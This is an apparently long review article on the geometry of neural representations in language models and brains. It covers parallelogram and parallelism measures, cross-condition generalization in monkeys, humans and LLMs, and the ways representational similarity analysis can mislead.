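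The same paper's evidence for Gemma 2 is weaker because it relies on the summed squared distance between matching items, which falls in the later layers as the right answer becomes more probable. But items can move closer together without their offsets becoming parallel, and a perfect parallelogram with long sides scores worse on this measure than an irregular figure with short ones. The paper acknowledges that its evidence about mechanisms is mostly correlational.

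### The choice of projection

An activation also carries information that has nothing to do with the relation, such as spelling or word length. Suppose one coordinate separates countries from their capitals by 1 and another records the number of letters. The offset from Peru to Lima is then (1, 0), and the offset from Switzerland to Bern is (1, −7). The cosine similarity of the two offsets is 0.14, but it rises to 1 if we ignore the letter count.

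In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, seem to correspond to recognizable concepts. Li and colleagues computed the offsets between features and grouped similar offsets, hoping that each group would represent a relation, but they found "mostly noise".

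Li and colleagues then examined the model's activations for pairs of words with known relations. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted here too. At the earliest layer, the offsets differed mainly along a direction that reflected word length. They used linear discriminant analysis to remove this and other distractions, and the parallelograms became much clearer.

Linear discriminant analysis takes labelled groups of points and finds the directions in which the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Here the points were offsets and the labels were their relations. The method removes any direction in which offsets with the same label disagree, such as word length, whether or not that direction is relevant to meaning, so the offsets should agree better afterwards.

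With enough dimensions, this can produce parallel offsets even when the original offsets are not parallel. For example, the offsets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a length of 0.71 along the diagonal, so they look identical in that direction. A third offset, (−1, 0), which wasn't used to choose the diagonal, comes out at −0.71 and points the opposite way. In general, for any 2,000 offsets in a space with 2,000 dimensions, there is a direction along which they are all exactly equal, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. The same method works for several relations at once, even if the word pairs are assigned to relations at random.

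Li and colleagues may well have uncovered real structure, since word length is a plausible source of noise. But they don't report testing this result on new word pairs or with shuffled labels, and without one of these tests we can't tell how much of the improvement the method created. They did use randomized data to test another claim in the paper, that features which tend to be active together also lie close together.

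*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes a case where such a test changed the conclusion. Earlier work had whitened a language model's vector space, which means rescaling it so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. It then found that related concepts lie at right angles and that the members of a category form the corners of a regular shape, like a triangle or a tetrahedron. The longer version of *Intricacies* applies the same procedure to random vectors from an untrained model and to nonsense categories made of unrelated words. Both show the same geometry, because almost any small set of directions in a space with so many dimensions is close to perpendicular.

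A projection is more trustworthy if its directions were chosen without using the word pairs it is tested on. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht and colleagues took the directions from the weights of Llama-2-7B. Earlier research had identified "concept heads", attention heads that copy the meaning of a word from one place in a text to another. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices that determine what the top 80 of these heads copy, and multiplied each word's activation by the sum.

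This raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China from 47% to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. Summing over all the attention heads worked less well, so the improvement depends on which heads are summed. For grammatical relations such as code:coding, heads that copy the exact form of a word generally worked better than concept heads.

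The scoring was harder than in the usual analogy test because the words in the question were possible answers, but easier because the program chose only among the words in the same task, whereas word2vec had to search a vocabulary of up to three million. Feucht and colleagues put a phrase such as "She travelled to" before each word. Without one, accuracy for currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" is ambiguous on its own. The method also failed for several relations. It can't work in principle for opposites, because the offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible".

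Feucht and colleagues could reduce the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy. Llama-2-7B therefore does contain parallelograms for some relations, in a part of its activations that its attention heads read. Liu and colleagues computed cosines over the whole activation, which could easily miss these parallelograms.

Even after a projection, a shift shared by a whole class can look like a relation between individual pairs. Replacing Athens − Greece with Athens − Peru in Llama-2-7B would test for this. If the sum still landed on Beijing, the match between Athens and Greece would be contributing nothing. The experiment also does not show that the model does this arithmetic when it answers a question. Showing that would require an intervention within the 256 dimensions.

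## Do parallel coding directions mark abstraction and better inference?

Neuroscientists treat the firing rates of many neurons as a vector and test whether the direction that encodes a variable stays the same when other variables change, which is much like testing for parallelograms. Their measures work for situations as well as for words, so researchers can use them while an animal, a person or a language model solves a problem that requires inference.

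### Decoding, generalization and parallelism

Suppose a network's activations depend on several variables with two values each, and x is one of them. Three measures describe how the activations encode x:

- Decoding accuracy is how often a linear classifier reads x correctly after training on examples of every combination of the variables. The test uses new examples of the same combinations.
- Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on combinations that were absent from its training. For example, the classifier might learn x only from cases where another variable, y, is 1, and then face cases where y is −1.
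- The parallelism score (PS) starts from the offsets between the average activation for one value of x and the average for the other, with one offset for each setting of the other variables. The score is the mean cosine between these offsets. If the conditions can pair up in several ways, researchers report the pairing with the highest score.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used these measures to define "abstract" precisely in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They count a variable as abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were at random positions. They also note the similarity to the parallelograms of word vectors.

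The PS closely resembles the offset concentration score, and both are high whenever two tight clusters lie far apart. Bernardi and colleagues treat clustering as the simplest form of abstraction, because a classifier that separates two clusters also works on unseen members of them. They therefore don't consider the PS flawed for being high in such cases.

### A square and a three-dimensional code

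An example with two variables, x and y, each either 1 or −1, shows the difference between encoding a variable and encoding it abstractly. The table gives two possible codes for x and y. The second has an extra coordinate, equal to x times y.

| x | y | Square | Three-dimensional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
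| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

The first coordinate is x in both codes, so decoding accuracy for x is perfect in both.

In the square, the offset from x = −1 to x = 1 is (2, 0) whether y is 1 or −1, so the PS is 1. A classifier trained on the two points with y = 1 learns to use the sign of the first coordinate. The same rule works when y is −1, so the CCGP is perfect.

In the three-dimensional code, the offset is (2, 0, 2) when y is 1 and (2, 0, −2) when y is −1. These offsets are at right angles, and the only other way to pair the points also gives offsets at right angles, so the PS is 0. A classifier trained on the points with y = 1 adds the first and third coordinates and checks the sign of the sum. The sum is 0 for both unseen points, so they lie on the classifier's boundary and its accuracy on them is at chance.

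But only the three-dimensional code lets a linear readout compute whether x differs from y. Its third coordinate is −1 when they differ and 1 when they match. In the square, the two points where x and y differ are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, a standard example of what a linear classifier can't do. So making coding directions more parallel does not help with every task.

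A code can also have both advantages. If the third coordinate shrinks to half its size, the offsets become (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. The classifier for x now classifies the unseen points correctly, and the third coordinate still shows whether x and y differ, though less reliably when there is noise. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of such compromises.

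With a third coordinate of ±0.9, the cosine is only 0.10, yet without noise the classifier still transfers perfectly, so a low PS doesn't rule out generalization. Something similar seems to happen in the brain. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from people chasing prey in a simple video game. The neural maps of the player's position and the prey's position occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, but linear decoders trained on one still worked on the other.

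If the third coordinate grows to ±2 instead, the classifier for x gets both unseen points wrong. The PS for x is still 0, but the PS for "x differs from y" rises to 0.6. Whether this is an improvement depends on which variable the task requires.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind in two macaques. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and only the combination predicted a reward (for example, blue with a square or green with a diamond). Early in training, colour, shape and their combination were all decodable from neurons in the prefrontal cortex. With practice, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the combination remained about as decodable as before. When new stimuli followed the same rule, the code for the combination came to generalize across the old and new sets.

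Wójcik and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which neurons respond strongly only to the combination. As with the stretched code, classifiers for colour and shape did worse than chance on unseen conditions, even though the code was efficient for the task.

### Monkeys that switch rules

Bernardi and colleagues developed their measures for a task with a hidden rule. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two monkeys did the task. Two of the images led to a reward when the monkey responded correctly. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action changed for all four images at once, without any signal. The two sets of rules are called contexts.

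After a switch, once the monkeys had seen one or more images under the new rules, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules. This is the behavioural sign of inference, because a monkey that learned each image separately would make a mistake on every image after a switch.

The task has eight conditions (four images in each of two contexts), which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Context is one of these splits. Bernardi and colleagues tested all 35 on recordings from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

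Just before an image appeared, most of the 35 splits were decodable in all three areas, but few generalized to unseen conditions. Context and the previous trial's value (whether it brought a reward) were among the few that did. The previous action was decodable in the hippocampus but generalized only in the two prefrontal areas.

After the image appeared, decoding accuracy for context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 0.9, but CCGP fell to chance. This drop may reflect the demands of the task rather than a failure of abstraction. The correct action depends on whether the context matches the image's group, which is the "x differs from y" problem. If context and image group formed a flat square, no linear readout could choose the action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the brain has to mix the two variables nonlinearly at this point, though they had too little data to examine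 the brief moment of decision. A parallel code may therefore work well for remembering the context, but a less parallel one may work better for acting on it.

They also compared correct trials with errors, using the period just before the image. CCGP for context was lower on errors in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas. Decoding accuracy did not differ significantly. It fell by similar amounts in the prefrontal areas, 0.063 and 0.053, but the estimates were about three times as uncertain, so these drops did not reach significance. The errors are good evidence that CCGP is related to performance, but weak evidence that decoding accuracy isn't, or that the format of the information matters more than its presence.

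Inference also does not require an abstract code for context. Bernardi and colleagues note that an animal could in principle infer the right action from an enormous look-up table of trial sequences. Geometry may be most useful for distinguishing such strategies. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* argues that rote learning and a strategy that uses the task's structure can produce equal scores, and that the geometry of prefrontal activity can reveal the difference.

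Parallel directions can also arise without anything we would call inference. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. All 35 ways to split the digits into two groups of four were decodable from the last hidden layer, but only these two had a CCGP significantly above chance. Training the network to output a variable was enough to make the directions for that variable parallel.

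### The human hippocampus

*The shape of our thoughts*, a summary for general readers, notes that the animals in the monkey study had trained extensively before the recordings began, so the data could not show whether the geometry appears when an individual learns to infer. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) studied this question in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Courellis's dissertation, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), describes the experiment in detail.

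Seventeen patients learned to press left or right for each of four images, and correct responses earned 25 or 5 cents. The correct button changed for all four images every 15 to 32 trials. After a switch, a patient's first response was usually wrong, and the first appearance of a different image then tested whether the patient had inferred that its button had changed too. A session counted as "inference present" if the patient was significantly above chance on these trials. The analysis covered 36 sessions and 2,694 neurons in six brain areas, including 494 in the hippocampus.

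In the hippocampus, cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) for context were above chance only in sessions with inference. Context as a whole was also decodable only in those sessions, so these results alone don't show whether the change was in the information about context or in its format. When the analysis was restricted to two images at a time, decoding accuracy for context was similar with and without inference (0.67 and 0.63), but CCGP and PS were significantly higher with inference, which points to a change in format. None of the other five areas showed the same change in how they encoded context.

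Like the square with a small third coordinate, the hippocampal code allowed a linear readout to extract more variables even as it became more abstract for context. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits rose from 0.57 to 0.62, and the split that depends most on nonlinear mixing became decodable.

Whether high transfer between contexts is related to inference depends on the variable being classified. In the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area that responds to what is on the screen, classifiers for image identity transferred well whether or not the patient could infer.

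Some patients began to infer only after an experimenter explained the task during a break of about four minutes between sessions. Their hippocampal geometry was similar to that of patients who discovered the rule themselves. Courellis also found the same pattern after matching the sessions for accuracy on ordinary trials, so better general performance doesn't explain it. But the evidence is still correlational, and it comes from neurons pooled across patients, so it describes a composite population rather than any one person's hippocampus.

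### The same task for language models

Zeng and Wang (2026) turned this task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They replaced the images with invented words such as "baf" and "teq", and set the rewards at $25 or $5 for a correct answer and $0 for a wrong one. A session had up to 320 trials in 10 to 16 blocks, and the rules reversed between blocks. On each trial, a model received the session's history and the current word, and its answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it gave the higher score.

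The history listed the correct response for every past trial, even when a model had chosen the other one. So the models could detect a switch from a single surprising line of text, whereas people had to learn of it from a reward of $0.

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They excluded sessions in which a model had not learned the current rules by the end of the blocks, and grouped the rest by accuracy on the first test of inference after each switch. Only 16.2% showed inference, and the share rose with model size (correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the parameter count).

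This division is rough because a session with 13 blocks has 12 switches and therefore only 12 such tests. Ten correct answers would be significantly better than chance but nine would not, so a session with 75% accuracy would count as having no inference.

They then recorded activations from all layers except the first and last, before and after the current word appeared in the prompt. These are the results for context:

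| Measure | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | After the word, no inference | After the word, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

After the word appeared, CCGP was 0.090 higher and PS was 0.081 higher in sessions with inference. The difference in CCGP was largest in the last third of the layers, at 0.155.

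In both groups, all three scores fell when the word appeared. CCGP fell similarly in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The explanation may be the same, because a model also has to combine the context with the word to choose its answer. In support of this, Zeng and Wang found that removing the parts of the activations that encode the word, the response and the outcome partly restored the regular geometry of context.

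No single CCGP score separates sessions with inference from sessions without it. Sessions without inference had a CCGP of 0.884 before the word appeared, far above the 0.666 for sessions with inference after it appeared. One reason is that most of the trials in these averages come well after a switch, when the recent history makes the context obvious, whereas inference is tested right after a switch. A model can have a clear and general code for context most of the time and still be slow to update it.

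The code for word identity is stronger evidence for the same point. When Zeng and Wang compared pairs of words across the two contexts, the PS for word identity was about 0.95 to 0.97 in both groups, with no significant difference between them. In the lower layers it was 0.876 with inference and 0.929 without. The PS for context, measured across pairs of words, was much lower but differed between the groups, at 0.495 with inference and 0.407 without.

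A near-perfect score for word identity is unsurprising, because the same word has just entered the prompt in both contexts and probably contributes much the same to the activation each time. Someone who measured only this variable would find nearly parallel directions in models that could not do the task.

The coding directions for some variables became less parallel in sessions with inference. The response was easier to decode but had a lower PS, and the outcome had both a lower CCGP and a lower PS. The evidence therefore supports a link between inference and the code for context, not parallelism in general.

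Even that link may partly reflect differences between models. The comparison pools sessions from all 11 models, and more of the sessions with inference come from larger models. If larger models also have more parallel codes for context, sessions with and without inference would differ in geometry even if geometry had nothing to do with success within any one model. Context PS did tend to rise with model size, and the correlation was significant before the word appeared (rank correlation of 0.66). Comparing sessions within each model would control for these differences, but the main significance test shuffled the labels "inference" and "no inference" across all sessions, which does not.

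Some of Zeng and Wang's evidence is less affected by this problem. Within the sessions that showed inference, the code for context was less regular on trials where the model made an error, especially as measured by PS. But errors are probably most common just after a switch, when the prompt contains the least evidence about the new context, and that lack of evidence alone could make the code less regular.

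### Training on the task and training on the geometry

Two further experiments fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both tested the models on invented words that did not appear in training.

In the first, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and outcomes in sequences from the task. In the other, which they call GeoStruct, they did not train the models to predict text at all. They trained them only to make certain directions parallel. Both kinds of training improved inference:

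| | Original models | Trained on task sequences | Trained only for parallel directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Training on task sequences also made context easier to decode (from 0.750 to 0.869) and raised its CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and its PS from 0.481 to 0.638. The training didn't target parallel directions, so they are a by-product of learning the task. This is further evidence that parallel directions and better inference go together, but it doesn't show that the geometry caused the improvement. The training could have improved inference in some other way and made the directions parallel as a side effect, as learning to sort digits did in the small network.

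GeoStruct is the more direct test, because it starts from the geometry. Its training loss, the quantity that training reduces, works as follows:

1. Take the activation at the current word in each trial, and average the activations within each of the eight combinations of context, correct response and outcome.
2. Subtract the averages for one context from those for the other, with response and outcome held fixed. This gives four offsets for context.
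3. Do the same for response and for outcome.
4. Penalize the model to the extent that the four offsets for each variable point in different directions.

This loss is nearly the PS itself, so a rise in PS afterwards shows only that the training worked. The important result is that accuracy on the first inference trial rose from below chance to 0.63, even though the loss never specifies whether the model should answer "left" or "right".

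However, the loss does use the answers, even though Zeng and Wang describe the method as needing no additional annotations. Step 1 sorts the activations by the correct response and by the true context, which is the hidden variable the model is supposed to infer. The training therefore provides information about which trials belong together while also pushing the directions to be parallel, and either could have produced the improvement.

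Control losses could separate these explanations. One control would use the same formula with shuffled labels. If inference still improved, neither the labels nor the particular geometry would be responsible. A second would use the correct labels to push the two contexts apart without making the offsets parallel. A third would make directions parallel for an irrelevant split of the eight conditions. Zeng and Wang report no such controls.

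They also report no tests on unrelated reasoning tasks. The models improved at the task whose structure defined the loss, but we don't know whether they became better or worse at arithmetic or logic, for example. The square gives a reason to check for harm, because training strongly for parallelism in some variables can make others harder to read out. If context, response and outcome all had perfectly parallel directions and each had its own axis, the eight conditions would form a box. A linear readout then could not recover which group the current word belongs to, because this depends on whether context and response match.

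### Parallelism in which layers?

A direct comparison of the two kinds of training might suggest that more parallelism went with less inference. The PS for context reached about 0.87 in some layers after GeoStruct but rose only to 0.638 after training on task sequences, and GeoStruct produced fewer sessions with inference.

The numbers don't support this, because they come from different layers. The 0.638 describes activations joined across all the intermediate layers, including the lower ones, where context is much less parallel (its PS there was 0.14 in the original models). The 0.87 describes only the higher layers, in models where GeoStruct was applied only to those layers. The 43.2% of sessions with inference probably comes from another version, which applied GeoStruct to all layers, since the gains in accuracy match.

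Comparing versions of GeoStruct with each other is safer. These are the gains in accuracy on the first inference trial, by the layers to which the loss applied:

| Layers | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.048 | 0.015 to 0.083 |
| Middle | 0.166 | 0.118 to 0.223 |
| Higher | 0.206 | 0.146 to 0.272 |
| All | 0.178 | 0.120 to 0.249 |

The gain from training the lower layers was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the geometry of the middle and higher layers changed little. Training the middle layers raised the PS to between about 0.67 and 0.78 in the middle and higher layers, and training the higher layers raised it further in the higher layers. Better inference therefore accompanied more parallel directions in the upper part of the network, but the confidence intervals for the last three versions overlap too much to rank them.

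The lower layers are a partial control, since the same loss with the same labels had little effect there. This makes it less likely that any training with these labels would have worked. But the effect in the middle and higher layers could still come from the labels rather than from parallelism, because information about context may be more useful in those layers.

A more direct test would keep the weights fixed and, right after a switch, add the offset between the two contexts to the model's activation to see whether its answers reverse. If the model uses a single direction for context, an offset computed from "baf" and "teq" should also reverse its answers to "zir" and "dru". If each word needed its own offset, the model would have information about context but no reusable direction for it.

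## What does representational similarity analysis show about reading geometry?

Offset measures test for one kind of arrangement within a single system. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, and researchers don't have to specify an arrangement in advance. Neuroscientists have used RSA since 2008 to compare brains, species and artificial networks, and they have found ways it can mislead. Some of these problems also affect tests for parallelograms.

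### Two tables and a correlation

Suppose a network with two units and a monkey with electrodes in three neurons both see a cat, a dog and a car. These are their invented responses:

| Stimulus | Network | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (5, 1, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Car | (3, 4) | (0, 1, 12) |

One can't compare these vectors directly, because they differ in length and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. RSA avoids the problem by first computing the distances between the stimuli within each system:

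| Pair | Network | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 12 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 13 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns of distances, which is 0.92 here. If we swap the monkey's responses to the dog and the car, its distances become 13, 12 and 5, and the score falls to −0.92. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, because scores this extreme would often arise by chance. A study with a hundred stimuli would have 4,950 pairs.

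In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain that large distances between faces and houses in a single table suggest that a brain area distinguishes the two categories, while small distances among faces suggest that it ignores the differences among faces. They note that researchers usually show each stimulus several times and average the responses. The most common measure of distance is 1 minus the correlation between two responses across neurons.

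Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA and popular in machine learning. It subtracts each system's average activation, fills the tables with dot products instead of distances, then treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine between the two.

### A feature can matter without standing out

Both methods give the most weight to whatever makes the activations differ most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this is also what matters most in the network's computation. They trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to output both perfectly, even for new lists.

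They then examined the last layer before the output. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

The network used both features. For each one, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activations predicted with and without the feature, then shifted the network's activations by a positive or negative multiple of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every list in the test without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because the activations for its two values were closer together.

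An invented example shows how such an imbalance affects RSA. One network represents the easy feature as 3.16 or −3.16 on one axis and the hard feature as 1 or −1 on another, so the easy feature has ten times the variance. Both are perfectly readable from the signs. Two other networks represent only one feature each, as 1 or −1. The four combinations of features form six pairs, two of each kind in this table:

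| The two stimuli differ in | Distance, both features | Distance, easy only | Distance, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy feature | 6.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Both features | 6.6 | 2 | 2 |

The network that does both tasks has an RSA score of almost exactly 1 with the easy-only network and −0.45 with the hard-only one. If its two axes had equal variance, both scores would be 0.5.

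Trained networks showed a similar pattern. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, two networks both computed odd-or-even features, but each looked more like a network that computed only easy features than like the other. Using cosines instead of distances made little difference.

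The easy feature dominates partly because networks learn it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features that were rare in the training data also accounted for less variance, even when the networks had learned them perfectly.

There are exceptions, so a fixed correction wouldn't work. In one experiment with images, ResNets, a common type of network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour more easily. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't work either. In the network with two outputs, at most two directions in the last layer can affect the answers, but equal weighting would count all the others just as much.

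The same bias affects the plots that often accompany claims about geometry. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variation, the network's output was perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. Someone looking at a two-dimensional plot would have concluded that the network had learned only the easy feature.

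### The same function from different geometries

Hard features also tend to have several natural representations. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of XOR, which means telling whether two inputs differ. One network might have a unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both are 1", and subtract the second from the first. Another network might have a unit for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1", and add them.

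| Inputs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both networks compute XOR without error, but the RSA score between them is −0.79. The first network has identical activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second has identical activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No transformation can turn either set of activations into the other, because each network distinguishes two inputs that the other does not.

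This complicates the common practice in neuroscience of measuring how well the brain activity of some individuals predicts that of others and treating the result as a "noise ceiling", the best score a model could get. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of the mismatch between individuals may come from different ways of computing the same thing rather than from noise. In their experiments, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy ones. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without being able to do the task.

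Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that the score can change even when the method of computation stays the same. They consider four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The stimuli point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

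If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is 0. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli now share one active neuron, so their dot product is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For a turn of φ degrees, up to 90, their dot product is sin φ × cos φ. At every angle, a linear readout can recover the direction of the stimulus exactly if its weights turn with the preferred directions.

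More neurons make the table more stable. When the number of neurons n is a multiple of four and each still responds to half the circle, the normalized similarities between neighbouring stimuli vary over a range of

(2/n) × tan(180°/n),

which is 0.5 for four neurons but only 0.10 for eight. However, training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of them.

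Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. The more the preferred angles of two networks differed, the lower their CKA score (correlation of −0.91). The angles had no clear relation to how well the networks reproduced the image (correlation of 0.03).

They don't regard this as a reason to abandon such tables. The tables show whether each neuron responds to one stimulus or a mixture, which a researcher may want to know. The codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If upright images mattered more than tilted ones, the angle could affect performance.

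### Similar tables from unlike systems

Other experiments found high scores for systems that have little in common, which Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. For example, if a set of pictures shows objects whose surfaces and shapes are similar in the same cases, a system that responds only to how surfaces reflect light and one that responds only to shape will produce similar tables.

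To demonstrate the effect, they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and ships. They trained other networks on the same pictures with one added pixel whose position revealed the class. For one of these networks, they arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the first network.

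The pixel-trained networks were perfectly accurate when the pixel was present and near chance when it was missing, so they had learned to look only for the pixel. On pictures with the pixel, the network trained with pixel positions arranged to match the class distances had about as high a similarity score with the ordinary network as two ordinary networks had with each other. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the class distances, even though that network also relied on the pixel. On pictures without the pixel, all the pixel-trained networks had low scores, so the score depended heavily on which pictures the researchers used.

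Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture matched the monkeys' neural activity as well as one trained on ordinary photographs.

In another experiment, the positions of the pixels or patches followed only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things on one side and inanimate things on the other, faces near faces and bodies near bodies. This was enough to match human brain data as well as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a lower score. The result answers much of the objection that the earlier matches were rigged because the researchers took the positions from the very geometry they wanted to match. Many properties of real pictures, such as colour and texture, probably follow the same category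 hierarchy.

Mismatched classes score high on the offset concentration measure for a similar reason. In both cases, a broad division of the items is enough to produce a high score, even if no finer structure matches.

These experiments show that a high RSA score does not establish that two systems use the same features. They don't show that published similarities between networks and brains come from such confounds. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require finding the confound in each case, which is hard with complex images. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* gives another reason for caution. It reports that small, unrepresentative groups of neurons can produce similar decoding results, and argues that standard measures can't distinguish shared circuits from similar overall outputs.

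### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much the geometry of a system's representations can differ, in principle, from the computation it performs. Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute with data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to a company, which would do calculations on them and return an encrypted answer that only the hospital could read. At each step, the company's computer holds a scrambled version of the correct intermediate result. The method works for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications.

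Without the key, you can't learn anything useful about the original numbers from the distances between their encrypted versions. A network with activations encrypted this way could complete every analogy correctly without a recognizable parallelogram in its activations. Its RSA score with an unencrypted copy of itself should be about zero.

Good reasoning therefore does not require tidy geometry. This is consistent with the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that a linear classifier reads the concepts, whereas decrypting requires a highly nonlinear procedure.

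There are reasons to expect ordinary networks to be less opaque than encrypted computation, which is designed to hide information and is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits push both brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. In their own small networks, for instance, adding a single vector was enough to change an answer.

They also note that separately trained systems often develop similar representations, which would be surprising if any format would work. This may be because only some representations are efficient to compute or easy to learn. A less encouraging explanation is that the same easy features dominate every system's activations, in which case the similarity would reveal little about how the systems do anything difficult.

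### What each measure ignores

Every geometric measure ignores some changes to the vectors and responds to others. Yao and colleagues sort common measures in this way, and the same approach works for comparing RSA with offsets:

| Change to the vectors | Exact parallelogram | Cosine between offsets | RSA with distances, or CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same vector to all | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
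| Rotate the space | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Enlarge everything equally | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Stretch one axis | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Move one pair without turning it | unchanged | unchanged | can change |

RSA with the more common correlation-based distance is less stable, because rotating the space can change it too.

The invented example of man (1,0), woman (1,1), king (4,0) and queen (4,1) shows how much the measures can disagree. The table compares two altered versions with the original:

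| Alteration | Cosine between the offsets | RSA score with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Move queen to (4,−1) | −1 | 0.98 |
| Stretch the gender axis tenfold | 1 | −0.39 |

Moving queen reverses the relation between king and queen, but only one of the six distances changes. The distance between woman and queen rises from 3 to 3.6, so the RSA result barely changes. Stretching the axis leaves a perfect parallelogram, but man is now closer to king than to woman.

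A parallelism score also differs from RSA in that the researcher chooses which variable to test. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, the offset for the hard feature is (0, 2) whether the easy feature is present or absent. These offsets are perfectly parallel no matter how little of the variance they account for, so a parallelism score would detect a feature that RSA almost misses. But the researcher has to know which feature to look for and hold the other one fixed. If the easy feature also changed, in opposite directions in the two pairs, the offsets would be (6.3, 2) and (−6.3, 2), with a cosine of −0.82.

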